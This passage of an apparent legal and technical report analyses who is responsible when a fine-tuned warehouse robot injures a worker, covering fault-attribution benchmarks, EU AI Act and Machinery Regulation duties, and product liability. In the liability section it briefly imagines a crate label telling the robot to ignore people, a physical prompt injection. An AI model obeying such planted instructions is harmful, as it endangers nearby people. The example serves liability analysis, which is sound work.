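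Du and Chen also simulated 300 accidents in which nobody was at fault. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, while language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

Audita's findings of culpability are only as sound as its list of duties. When Du and Chen changed only the duty standard, culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases, so the result depends heavily on who writes that list. They propose that the parties register the standard before an incident, or that the investigator declare it openly afterwards. Registering it in advance seems much better, as with reference versions.

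None of this evidence comes from a physical robot, since the live failures were mistakes in mathematics and the robots were simulated. Audita also grades commands that pass between parties, so it could assess the operator's order or a signed change to the speed limit, but not layers inside one set of weights. Separating the base model's share from the fine-tune's would still require the crossed training. Audita also cannot detect influences outside the record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between parties off the record, it missed some of the responsibility but did not wrongly assign responsibility to anyone as a result.

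### Language models as judges of fault

Asking a language model to identify the responsible party from the log takes much less work than replaying the accident. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test how well this works, using 184 failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

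Three experts also found the logs hard to label. They spent about 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers. Part of the difficulty comes from Zhang and colleagues' definition of the decisive error as the earliest single mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is a form of the but-for test under which only one agent can be blamed. Zhang and colleagues also assume that once a mistake is corrected, the later steps go right, so if two mistakes were each enough to cause the failure, the earlier one gets all the blame. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the same logs, an agent whose job was to check or direct the others stayed silent during the decisive error, but a different agent was labelled as responsible.

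A larger successor, Who&When Pro, has more reliable labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. But each run has only one inserted cause, so a high score would not show that a judge could handle the running case, where the fine-tune and the prompt both contributed.

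Newer methods have improved on the early results. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compared on both parts of Who&When, though all of them identified the agent at fault much more accurately than the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that language models still do badly when asked directly for the answer, and investigates whether they hold the right answer internally without stating it. Du and Chen's main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, now an old model, and current models would probably read a log more accurately.

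Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based on a finished log, however carefully the log is read, cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. For example, CulpaBench contains two accidents with identical message texts. Both commands took effect in one accident, but in the other somebody had locked out the second machine. A judge that sees only the text must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

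Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to run the alternative and measure how faithfully the replay reproduces the original. They restored saved states of a software test environment from 24 points and ran each copy five times. The five runs always agreed with one another, but at the higher of two simulated failure rates they differed from the original run at 20 of the 24 points. The saved states had left out the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. Investigators would miss such an error if they compared replays only with one another, so they need to check at least one unaltered replay against the recording of the accident.

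## Establishing each company's safety duties under EU law

Replays and retraining can show what helped to cause the worker's injury, but not what each company was required to do. In the European Union, most of these duties come from the AI Act, which covers AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them, and the Machinery Regulation, which covers the safety of machines, including their software. High-risk AI in a robot was due to fall under both laws until the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, largely separated them.

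### How the 2026 amendment changed the rules for machinery

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Makers of products covered by a law in Section A must follow the AI Act's high-risk rules directly, alongside the product law. The laws in Section B are supposed to contain equivalent AI rules themselves. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks.

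Only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in a machine, and none of them requires a company to build or use a robot safely. Article 6(1) sets the test for whether the AI is high-risk, Article 60a lets national governments permit trials in real conditions, and the rest mainly amend other laws and deal with the transition.

By 2 August 2028, the European Commission must add the equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which lists health and safety requirements for machines. It will do so through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. In this case, they have two months to object.

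| AI Act provision | Subject | Must the delegated acts reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter III, Section 2 | Risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Yes |
| Article 17 | Quality management | Yes |
| Article 19 | Keeping logs | Yes |
| Article 72 | Monitoring the product after sale | Yes |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents | Yes |
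| Article 25 | Information and help between companies in the supply chain | No |
| Article 26 | Duties of the operator | No |

The provisions on the list bind the provider, which for a machine will normally be the manufacturer. The two missing articles would have bound the other companies. The Commission might struggle to add them, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery* (2023) defines the Annex III requirements as requirements for the design and construction of products. A rule on how an operator words its instructions, or on what a model developer tells its customers, does not fit that description well.

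No draft of these acts appears to be public yet. The Commission's machinery expert group met in April 2026, shortly before negotiators agreed on the change. Its draft minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (European Commission, 2026), mention a subgroup writing about AI for a non-binding guide to the Machinery Regulation.

### The dispute over the change

Supporters of the change mainly want to spare manufacturers from doing the same work twice. EUROGIP gives the example of an anti-collision device that uses AI, whose maker might have needed one assessment for the AI and another for the complete machine. Industry welcomed the Omnibus for this reason, according to an assessment published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. Parliament and the Council told the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

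Trade unions are less happy with the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that it leaves workers' safeguards uncertain until 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. Nobody has a record that would show whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. Until 2028, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements. Ståhl and Romani reply that standards cannot create protections that the legislation does not guarantee.

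They are right about standards, but the delay is a weaker objection than it looks. The AI Act's high-risk rules for products also start on 2 August 2028, so workers lose no time if the Commission meets its deadline. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise that manufacturers must still assess AI risks in the meantime, using current technical knowledge where no harmonised standard exists. The loss of Articles 25 and 26 is more serious because it could be permanent. Ståhl and Romani want the companies that design, make and deploy the technology to be accountable, and without those articles the law specifies much less about the duties of anyone except the manufacturer.

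### Whether the warehouse robot is high-risk

The delegated acts will cover only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). Such AI must be a safety component of a product or a regulated product itself. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale.

AI can be a safety component either because it is meant to reduce risks or because its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the second case with AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but a fault could produce carbon monoxide. The guidelines predate the Omnibus, which kept both cases. A model that moves a robot's arm through an aisle should easily qualify as a safety component and so meet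 this first condition, even if its developer sells it only to save labour.

The second condition is harder to meet. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the machines that need special assessment procedures, but robots are not a category of their own. Manufacturers of machines in Part A must always involve an independent notified body. Manufacturers of machines in Part B can assess their own products if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards, although Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that self-assessment does not stop the AI from being high-risk.

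One entry in Part A covers machinery with built-in machine learning that ensures a safety function and has fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. In the running case, the speed limit is ordinary software and nobody trained the model to stop near people, so the learned part of the robot ensures no safety function. The robot therefore probably needs no third-party assessment. If so, its AI is not high-risk and the new requirements would not apply to it. If the integrator had relied on the model to stop the arm, those requirements might apply. An integrator can therefore avoid the stricter rules by giving the AI no safety function, even though the lack of such a function helped cause this accident.

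Industry representatives consider the meaning of this entry unsettled, according to IBF Solutions, and the *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* warns that the choice of assessment procedure can affect how companies design their software. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, finds the wording clear enough and regards checks by notified bodies as crucial. The unions have a good case for independent checks, but the wording is less clear than they suggest, because "self-evolving" is as debatable here as in the Regulation's rule on recording safety decisions.

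The Commission could also add a new category to Part A. One ground is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and this seems to fit humanoids well. A contractor is already studying accident data for the Commission, and members of the expert group asked it to find out whether the machine itself was at fault in each accident. Finding this out would require much of the same evidence and replay work that investigators need in the running case.

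### What the integrator, fine-tuner and operator must do

The integrator has by far the most duties. Under the Machinery Regulation, it is the manufacturer if it makes the robot, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. From 20 January 2027, a manufacturer must ensure that the whole robot meets the requirements in Annex III, even if other companies supplied the parts or trained the model. Those requirements cover the risk of contact with moving parts where people and machines share a space, so an integrator would find it hard to defend raising the robot's speed limit near people without assessing the added risk.

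If the future requirements applied to the robot, the integrator would also be responsible for the training data, including the demonstrations the fine-tuner chose. The AI Act requires data that suit the setting in which the system will work, so demonstrations filmed in empty aisles would look inadequate for a robot that works among people.

A robot maker cannot easily avoid being the manufacturer by shipping a robot without its model. A machine that lacks only the software for the specific application its maker intended is still a machine under the Regulation. But a general-purpose robot body that cannot yet perform a specific application may be partly completed machinery. A company that builds machines for its own use, as Amazon does with Proteus, also counts as their manufacturer.

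The fine-tuner has almost no direct duties under machinery law, because it worked for the integrator and did not sell the robot. It would become a manufacturer if it separately sold safety software, such as an add-on that detects people and stops the arm. Software meets the Regulation's definition of a safety component only if the robot can work without it or with a normal component in its place. An action model that the robot needs in order to move would usually fall outside this definition, but a developer that advertises its model as stopping for people should not rely on this, because a customer could replace it with an ordinary model. If the fine-tuner sells no safety software, its duties depend mainly on its contract with the integrator. Fine-tuning a robot after its sale is riskier, because a substantial modification can make the fine-tuner answerable as the manufacturer.

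Article 26 of the AI Act would have required the operator to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people and tell workers about the system before using it. The delegated acts need not reproduce these duties. General workplace-safety law still applies, and the Machinery Regulation lets national governments add rules to protect workers who use machines. Whether the order to clear the aisle "without pausing" breached a duty may therefore depend on the country.

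Read literally, the Omnibus could also leave an operator with a training duty under the AI Act for a less risky robot but not for a riskier one. Article 4 of the Act requires companies that use AI to support their staff's understanding of it. The article applies to AI that is not high-risk, but it is not among the few that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. Parliament and the Council are unlikely to have wanted this result, and workplace-safety law will usually require some training anyway.

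### Whether a robot model is a general-purpose AI model

The base-model developer's main EU safety duties depend on whether its model is a general-purpose AI model. Providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has enforced these rules since 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Because the rules apply to the model rather than the machine, moving machinery to Section B probably does not change them.

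The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a computer performs) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if it passes the test. Other models can qualify without passing if they are general enough.

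A language planner such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 works in text, so it fits the test well if its training used enough computing power. A vision-language-action model is harder to classify because it outputs movements. The guidelines exclude models trained only to play chess or to model physical systems, even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer could argue that moving an arm is just as narrow. But the statutory definition mentions no type of output. Hacker and Holweg criticise the Commission's earlier suggestion that a model limited to writing code is narrow, because code can serve finance, medicine and many other fields. Their argument applies at least as well to a model that can open fridges, fold clothes and move crates.

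A model trained only to pick parcels should therefore probably not count as general-purpose, but one with skills as broad as π0.7's could well qualify under the exception. If the broader model can still answer questions in text, it may qualify without the exception. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

Even if the base model in the running case qualifies as a general-purpose AI model, its developer does not have to train it to stop near people. Models with "systemic risk" carry stricter duties to assess and reduce risks, but the AI Act presumes such risk only above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The developer is more likely to have breached its duty to inform. An integrator needs to know that nobody trained the model to stop for people, so the developer could defend the missing training much more easily than a failure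 to document it.

A developer need not supply the documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights, architecture and information on use, and makes no money from the model, and if the model has no systemic risk. A company that downloads such a model may then have no right to learn what the developer knows about the model's weaknesses.

An integrator can also become the model's provider without training anything. This happens if a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded use of its model in the EU, but the integrator builds the model into a robot and sells the robot there. The integrator then has the duties for both the model and the machine.

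### How much fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

The Commission considers a fine-tuner to be the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it has significantly changed the original. Its indicative threshold is one third of the computing power used to train the original:

C(fine-tune) > C(original) / 3.

A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed (small pieces of text, images or other data). Suppose the base model in the running case has 5 billion parameters and took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. This is plausible, since the Commission's eight reference models range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The threshold is then 10²³ FLOP.

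Suppose also that the fine-tuner recorded 50 hours of demonstrations, took ten training examples from each second, and went through the data ten times. At 1,000 tokens per example, the calculation is:

- Examples: 50 × 3,600 × 10 = 1.8 million.
- Tokens processed: 1.8 million × 1,000 × 10 = 1.8 × 10¹⁰.
- Compute: 6 × (5 × 10⁹) × (1.8 × 10¹⁰) = 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

This is about 0.5% of the threshold. The fine-tuner would need about 9,300 hours of demonstrations to reach it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes fine-tuners that become providers as exceptional, and few robot fine-tuners seem likely to become providers soon.

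If the fine-tuner does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². Fine-tuning on only about 3,100 hours of demonstrations would then reach it. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore lower the threshold at which its customers become providers, so a large fine-tuner has good reason to ask for the figure.

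The same test may apply to the developer, because a company that turns another firm's language model into a robot model modifies the original, much as a fine-tuner does. If training that language model took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, one training pass over about 93,000 hours of robot recordings would reach the threshold under the same assumptions.

The test is even harder to apply when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's cloud service, because the European Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding which company made the modification. A customer that supplies demonstrations but never receives the weights could argue that the developer modified its own model.

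A company that becomes a provider by crossing the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added, unless the original model had systemic risk. Compute is also a poor measure of danger. In the running case, fine-tuning on the accident dataset raised the contact rate on base A from 3% to 30%, yet on these figures it used less than 0.2% of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg suggest combining a compute threshold with an assessment of the risks that a modification creates or increases. This would take more work, but it could identify the warehouse fine-tune as dangerous, which the Commission's test could not. The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a small fine-tune is no defence against a claim for damages.

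### Robots that Article 25 can still reach

The supply-chain duties in Article 25 still apply directly to high-risk AI in Section A products, including medical devices and toys. They also apply to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as evaluating workers' performance. If the operator used the robot's cameras to score how fast its staff worked, that use would be high-risk even though the robot is a machine. The rules for these uses start on 2 December 2027, eight months before the rules for products.

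Under Article 25, a company takes over as provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The operator that starts scoring its staff would meet the third condition and take on a provider's duties for a system it did not build.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it still has to help. The European Parliament and Council have now specified three kinds of help:

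- enough technical documentation for the new provider to check compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted access for testing and validation.

In a hospital version of the running case, a company might retrain a high-risk lifting robot, already certified as a medical device, for a new group of patients. If the original provider knew that the arm did not reliably stop for people, it would have to tell the company. The same information could have prevented the accident in the warehouse, but Article 25 does not require anyone to share it there.

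The original provider can opt out of the duty to cooperate by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is reasonable for a company that sells a cleaning robot and later finds a customer using it to score staff. But opting out is also very easy, because one sentence in a licence could remove that duty while the new provider keeps all of its own. A company that advertised its robot for hospitals and then forbade high-risk use in the small print should not expect the opt-out to work.

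Under Article 25(4), model developers and other suppliers must agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information, technical access and other help it needs. The opt-out does not apply to this paragraph. Free and open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models are exempt, so a developer of open weights could owe help under Article 25(4) even where it is exempt from the ordinary documentation duty. It is hard to see how such a developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its model.

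The Omnibus also made breaches of these duties punishable by fines, which do not go to injured people. The maximum is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of EUR 2 billion could face a fine of up to EUR 60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and for slightly larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of EUR 100 million could face a fine of up to EUR 3 million.

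Two other changes could narrow the reach of Article 25. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where companies can skip some AI Act duties, possibly including those in Article 25, because a Section A product law already gives equal or better protection. Also, a company that sells the first unit of a robot before the rules start can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Companies will probably dispute whether updating the weights is such a change, and the question will come up quickly for robots that receive a new model every few months.

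### Where a home robot falls

A robot that folds laundry in a private home may fall outside both sets of AI rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they are covered by the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A home robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. It is less certain that a humanoid is a "household appliance", but a maker could reasonably argue that a machine sold to do housework is one.

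If the exclusion applies, the robot falls under Section A again, because the radio equipment law is still listed there. In principle, the AI Act could then apply in full, including Article 25. But the robot's AI would be high-risk only if the product needed a third-party assessment for reasons of health and safety. The European Parliament and Council made clear that an assessment required only because of radio interference does not count. Makers of radio equipment can generally assess its physical safety themselves, so the home robot's AI would probably not be high-risk. The European Commission likewise expects many smart home appliances not to be high-risk, although its draft guidelines do not exempt consumer products as a group.

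General product-safety law would still apply, as would any duties of the model's developer. But the maker would avoid both the AI Act's high-risk rules and the AI requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law. This is hard to justify when small children may be near the robot, since they are less able than a trained warehouse worker to keep clear of a moving arm. If the maker also intended the same model of robot for hotels, the robot would no longer be purely a household appliance, and the Machinery Regulation would probably apply.

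## Deciding who must compensate the injured person under the new EU rules

A home robot that falls outside both sets of AI rules is still a product, and so is the warehouse robot in the running case. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes the companies behind a defective product strictly liable for injuries. A court must first check that the Directive applies to the robot. To decide who owes the worker EUR 200,000, it must then establish whether each item is a product, who made it, who made its components, whether the manufacturer controlled their integration, whether anyone modified the robot later, and whether a defence applies.

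### Which robots the new rules cover

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A company places a robot on the market when it first supplies it in the EU. If it builds a robot and uses it without selling it, it puts the robot into service. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that the original text had "after 9 December". Since the old Directive, 85/374/EEC, covers products from before 9 December, neither law would have covered a robot first sold on that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

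The applicable law depends on when the robot was sold, not when the accident happened. A robot sold in November 2026 that injures someone in 2030 falls under the old law, while an identical robot sold in January 2027 falls under the new one. Claims expire ten years after the sale under both laws, so injured people could still bring cases under the old law in late 2036.

The old law also imposes strict liability, so the integrator's position would be much the same. But the worker would find it harder to sue the fine-tuner or the model developer, because lawyers disputed whether software was a product (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

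A later change can bring an older robot under the new law. The European Union describes a substantially modified product as a new product dating from the modification, though it does so in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* goes further and suggests that any "substantial modification or update" may have this effect. That seems too broad for a routine update, at least for the robot as a whole. But the update is itself software, so a developer that first supplies new weights in 2027 for a robot sold in 2026 might be liable for the weights under the new law, while the old law still governs the robot.

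Each member state has to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many looked likely to be late. In August, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany has since finished. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag passed its act on 8 October and the act appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament. So at least four of the 27 states were ready in early December, and others with advanced drafts, such as the Netherlands and Slovakia, may have been too. Northern Ireland has the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026).

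If a state misses the deadline, the worker generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company. The court would apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows, and the worker might have a claim against the state for the delay.

National laws should not differ much, because member states may not give more or less protection than the Directive except where it allows them to. But Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that Denmark's draft law would also make distributors liable unless they can show they were not at fault. Courts may have to decide whether such additions are lawful.

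### Software, hosted models and free releases

The Directive defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software, whether it is stored on the robot or runs in the cloud. The recitals treat AI system providers as manufacturers of software. Information, such as the text of an e-book or "the mere source code of software", is not a product. Model weights seem hard to exclude on the same ground. A developer might argue that they are also just a file of numbers, but they determine how the robot moves when the software runs, and the Directive's definition of a component covers intangible items.

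A prompt is much closer to information than to a product, so the operator does not become a manufacturer by ordering the robot to clear the aisle. Because the integrator's standing instructions come with the robot, a court would probably assess them as part of its design.

A hosted model may also be a "related service", a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The Directive treats such a service as a component. Internet access is not a related service, so the integrator is not liable for a network failure itself. But a robot that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection can still be defective. An integrator that runs its action model in the cloud needs to ensure the arm stops safely if the next action chunk never arrives.

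Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A university laboratory that publishes a robot model for anyone to use, change and pass on would normally owe the worker nothing, even if an integrator builds that model into a robot and sells it. The integrator is then liable for the model's defects.

The exemption is less certain for companies that give models away. Supplying software for money is commercial, and so is supplying it for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. But a free product can also be part of a commercial activity. Physical Intelligence released the weights of π0 online and now also sells access to newer models, so a court could regard that release as part of its business. Januschewsky, who builds software commercially, would not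 expect the exemption to cover a free tool on a company's website, but is not certain. That seems right for a release meant to attract paying customers. A developer could respond that, according to the recitals to the EU rules, publishing software in an open repository does not in itself make it available on the market. However, a developer that publishes only the weights, or restricts how people may use them, may also fail to meet the description of free and open-source software.

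### Why the integrator owes the full amount

The integrator is the robot's manufacturer because it built the robot and sold it under its own name. It is liable if the robot was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This particular worker's own expectations of the robot do not matter.

A robot meant to work near people would probably fail this test if it drove its arm into one of them at a raised speed. The court has to consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as a machine user's lapse of concentration. A manager's instruction to clear an aisle "without pausing" is at least as foreseeable. The integrator could not avoid liability by printing a warning in the manual, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. If the robot also breached a mandatory safety rule,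 the worker would have less to prove.

The integrator is also liable for defects in the components it chose to build in. Even if the court traced the whole accident to the base model or the fine-tune, the integrator would owe the worker EUR 200,000.

None of the defences is likely to help it much:

- A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The integrator raised the speed limit before the sale, so this defence fails. If it had raised the limit later through an update, the defence would also fail, because it does not cover defects due to software within the manufacturer's control.
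- A manufacturer is not liable if complying with the law caused the defect, but no law required the higher speed.
- The "development risk" defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Engineers have long known that a fast arm can hurt people.

Model developers are more likely to rely on the development risk defence, for instance where harmless fine-tuning unexpectedly removes a model's safety behaviour. Published experiments on language models now make it hard to argue that nobody could have known of this risk. The defence also weakens the longer a company keeps control, because if a developer hosts a model and can still update it, the relevant knowledge includes what researchers discover during that time. Finland's draft law would not allow the defence, whereas Germany has chosen to keep it, according to Inside Privacy.

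The compensation can cover medical costs, lost income and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers pain and suffering if national law provides for this. An insurer that has paid the worker and taken over the claim can sue the integrator. The operator cannot claim under the Directive for its own broken crates, because only natural persons have a right to compensation and the Directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes.

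### When the component makers are liable too

The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it, or authorised or consented to its integration. The integrator built both the base model and the fine-tune into the robot, so the developer and the fine-tuner both meet the integration condition.

An integrator does not consent to the installation of another model merely by making it technically possible, recommending a brand or not forbidding it. If the operator downloads an unapproved "shelf-stacking" model and it injures a worker, the worker may have to sue the model's maker. If the integrator had advertised the model as one of the robot's features, the integrator would be liable too. The European Union gives the example of a smart television sold with a video application that the buyer must download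 from another company.

The fine-tuner supplied changed weights, which are software. It could argue that it sold a service, which the Directive does not cover as such, but this would be more convincing if its engineers had only helped the integrator train the model on the integrator's own computers. The crossed training suggests that the fine-tune was defective, because careful demonstrations would have prevented most contacts with a neutral prompt. However, replacing the fine-tune alone did not reduce contacts under the operator's actual order, so the fine-tuner may still dispute that the defect caused this injury.

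The worker would find it harder to show that the base model was defective. Under the Directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the worker cannot win just by pointing to base B, which stops near people. The court would consider the developer's description of the base model and the uses it was offered for. A clear statement that the model had not been trained to stop for people would help the developer. It could not excuse an unsafe finished robot, but professional integrators can reasonably expect less from an unfinished component. If the developer had advertised the model as safe around people, the worker's case would be much stronger.

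### The defence that the finished robot was badly designed

A component maker can also escape liability by proving that the finished product's defect is attributable to its design or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. Both suppliers would probably try this defence.

The developer can argue that the integrator designed a robot that needed to stop near people, chose a base model without that ability, and then weakened the speed limit that might have made up for it. This defence looks strong if the developer disclosed what the model could not do. Otherwise, the integrator can answer that it had no way of knowing about the model's weakness when it designed the robot.

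The fine-tuner's defence depends largely on what the integrator asked for. If the integrator ordered fast demonstrations in empty aisles, the fine-tuner followed instructions and has a good defence. If the integrator asked only for a model that clears aisles quickly, the fine-tuner itself chose to leave people out of the demonstrations, and its defence is much weaker. The fine-tuner has to prove that it followed instructions, so it should keep a copy of the order.

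The fine-tuner can also blame the robot's design, because restoring the old speed limit prevented most contacts even with the same fine-tune in place. The integrator can reply that the raised limit made little difference once investigators had replaced both the fine-tune and the prompt. The Directive does not specify whether the defence works if the design was only partly at fault. If partial fault were enough, a component maker could escape liability whenever the integrator had also made a mistake, and the worker would often lose the right to claim from the component maker as well as the integrator. It would be better to limit the defence to cases where the design or instructions explain the defect without any separate fault in the component. This reading is hard on a fine-tuner that contributed little to the harm, because the worker could then claim the full EUR 200,000 from it.

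The worker could do so because the Directive makes companies liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. If the integrator and the fine-tuner are both liable, the worker can recover full compensation from either one, but only once. The company that paid may then have recourse against the other.

A contract between the companies cannot reduce what they owe the worker, even if the developer writes "no liability for use near people" into its licence or the fine-tuner limits its liability to its fee. National law may not cap compensation either.

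If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither in the EU, they can claim from a fulfilment service provider, a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch. This could matter for home robots bought online. If no liable company in the EU can be identified, the injured person can ask a shop that only distributes the robot to name one or to name its own supplier. The shop becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month.

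### Why the operator is usually outside the Directive

The Directive applies to "economic operators", which are manufacturers, providers of related services, authorised representatives, importers, fulfilment service providers and distributors. A company that only uses a robot is none of these, so the operator owes the worker nothing under the Directive, even if its order helped cause the injury.

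The worker may still have a claim against the operator under national law, for example if the operator was careless. The Directive does not affect such claims, accident insurance or social security. In Germany, statutory accident insurance largely replaces an injured worker's claim against the employer, so the strict liability of the robot's manufacturer matters more for any loss the insurance does not cover.

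A user that makes its own robots counts as their manufacturer. Amazon, for example, would count as the manufacturer of any Proteus robot it first put into service in the EU after 8 December 2026.

### Why an outsider's act does not reduce the compensation

Since the operator is not liable under the Directive, the integrator might ask the court to deduct the part of the damage that the operator caused. With a Shapley share of 1/6 for the prompt, that would be about EUR 33,000. The court would have to refuse, because the manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage.

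The recitals to the rules give the example of somebody exploiting a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. A similar attack on a robot might consist of sticking a label on a crate that tells the robot to ignore people. If the robot obeyed the label and injured a worker, the integrator could not reduce the compensation by blaming the attacker. Otherwise the worker would have to recover part of the loss from someone who may have no money and whom the police may never find. The integrator had at least some chance to design a robot that ignores such labels, and it can buy insurance.

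The rule applies only if the product was defective. If an exceptionally skilled attacker got past a robot's reasonable protections, a court might find no defect, and the integrator would then owe nothing under the Directive.

The worker's own carelessness, however, can reduce the compensation. If the worker had climbed over a barrier and the court attributed 20% of the damage to that, the award could fall to EUR 160,000. The operator's failure to install a safety update would not reduce the worker's compensation. That failure might help the integrator avoid liability if the robot had been safe when sold and needed the update only because of a newly discovered vulnerability, since installing the update was beyond the integrator's control.

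### If the operator fine-tunes the robot after delivery

Suppose instead that the integrator delivered the robot with the careful fine-tune, which kept the contact rate at 3% even with the higher speed limit. The operator wanted faster work, so it trained the model further on its own fast demonstrations, which raised the contact rate to 30%. The robot then hit the worker.

If the integrator authorised this fine-tuning, for instance by selling a training tool for it, the modification was within its control. The integrator would then remain liable and could not argue that the defect arose after the sale.

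Without the integrator's consent, the operator may become liable as the robot's manufacturer. This requires a substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control, after which the operator makes the robot available or puts it into service. The operator has two technical objections:

- It could argue that the fine-tuning was not outside the integrator's control, because the Directive's definition of control also includes the mere ability to supply software updates. This would be a strange result, since the integrator had no say in the operator's training. The part of the definition that deals specifically with modifications requires the manufacturer to carry them out, authorise them or consent to them, and that part seems the better guide.
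- It could argue that it did not put the robot into service, because this normally means the first use of a product that nobody has yet sold. But the European Union's recitals treat a substantially modified product as new and as put into service when the modification is made, so continuing to use the robot would probably be enough.

The harder question is whether the fine-tuning was "substantial". Three EU laws define the term differently.

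| Law | What must have been unforeseen | Effect of the change | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive, own test | A change in performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee | Changes the nature of a hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk | None |
| Machinery Regulation | A physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan | Affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk | The change requires new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength |
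| AI Act | A change that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan | Affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose | None |

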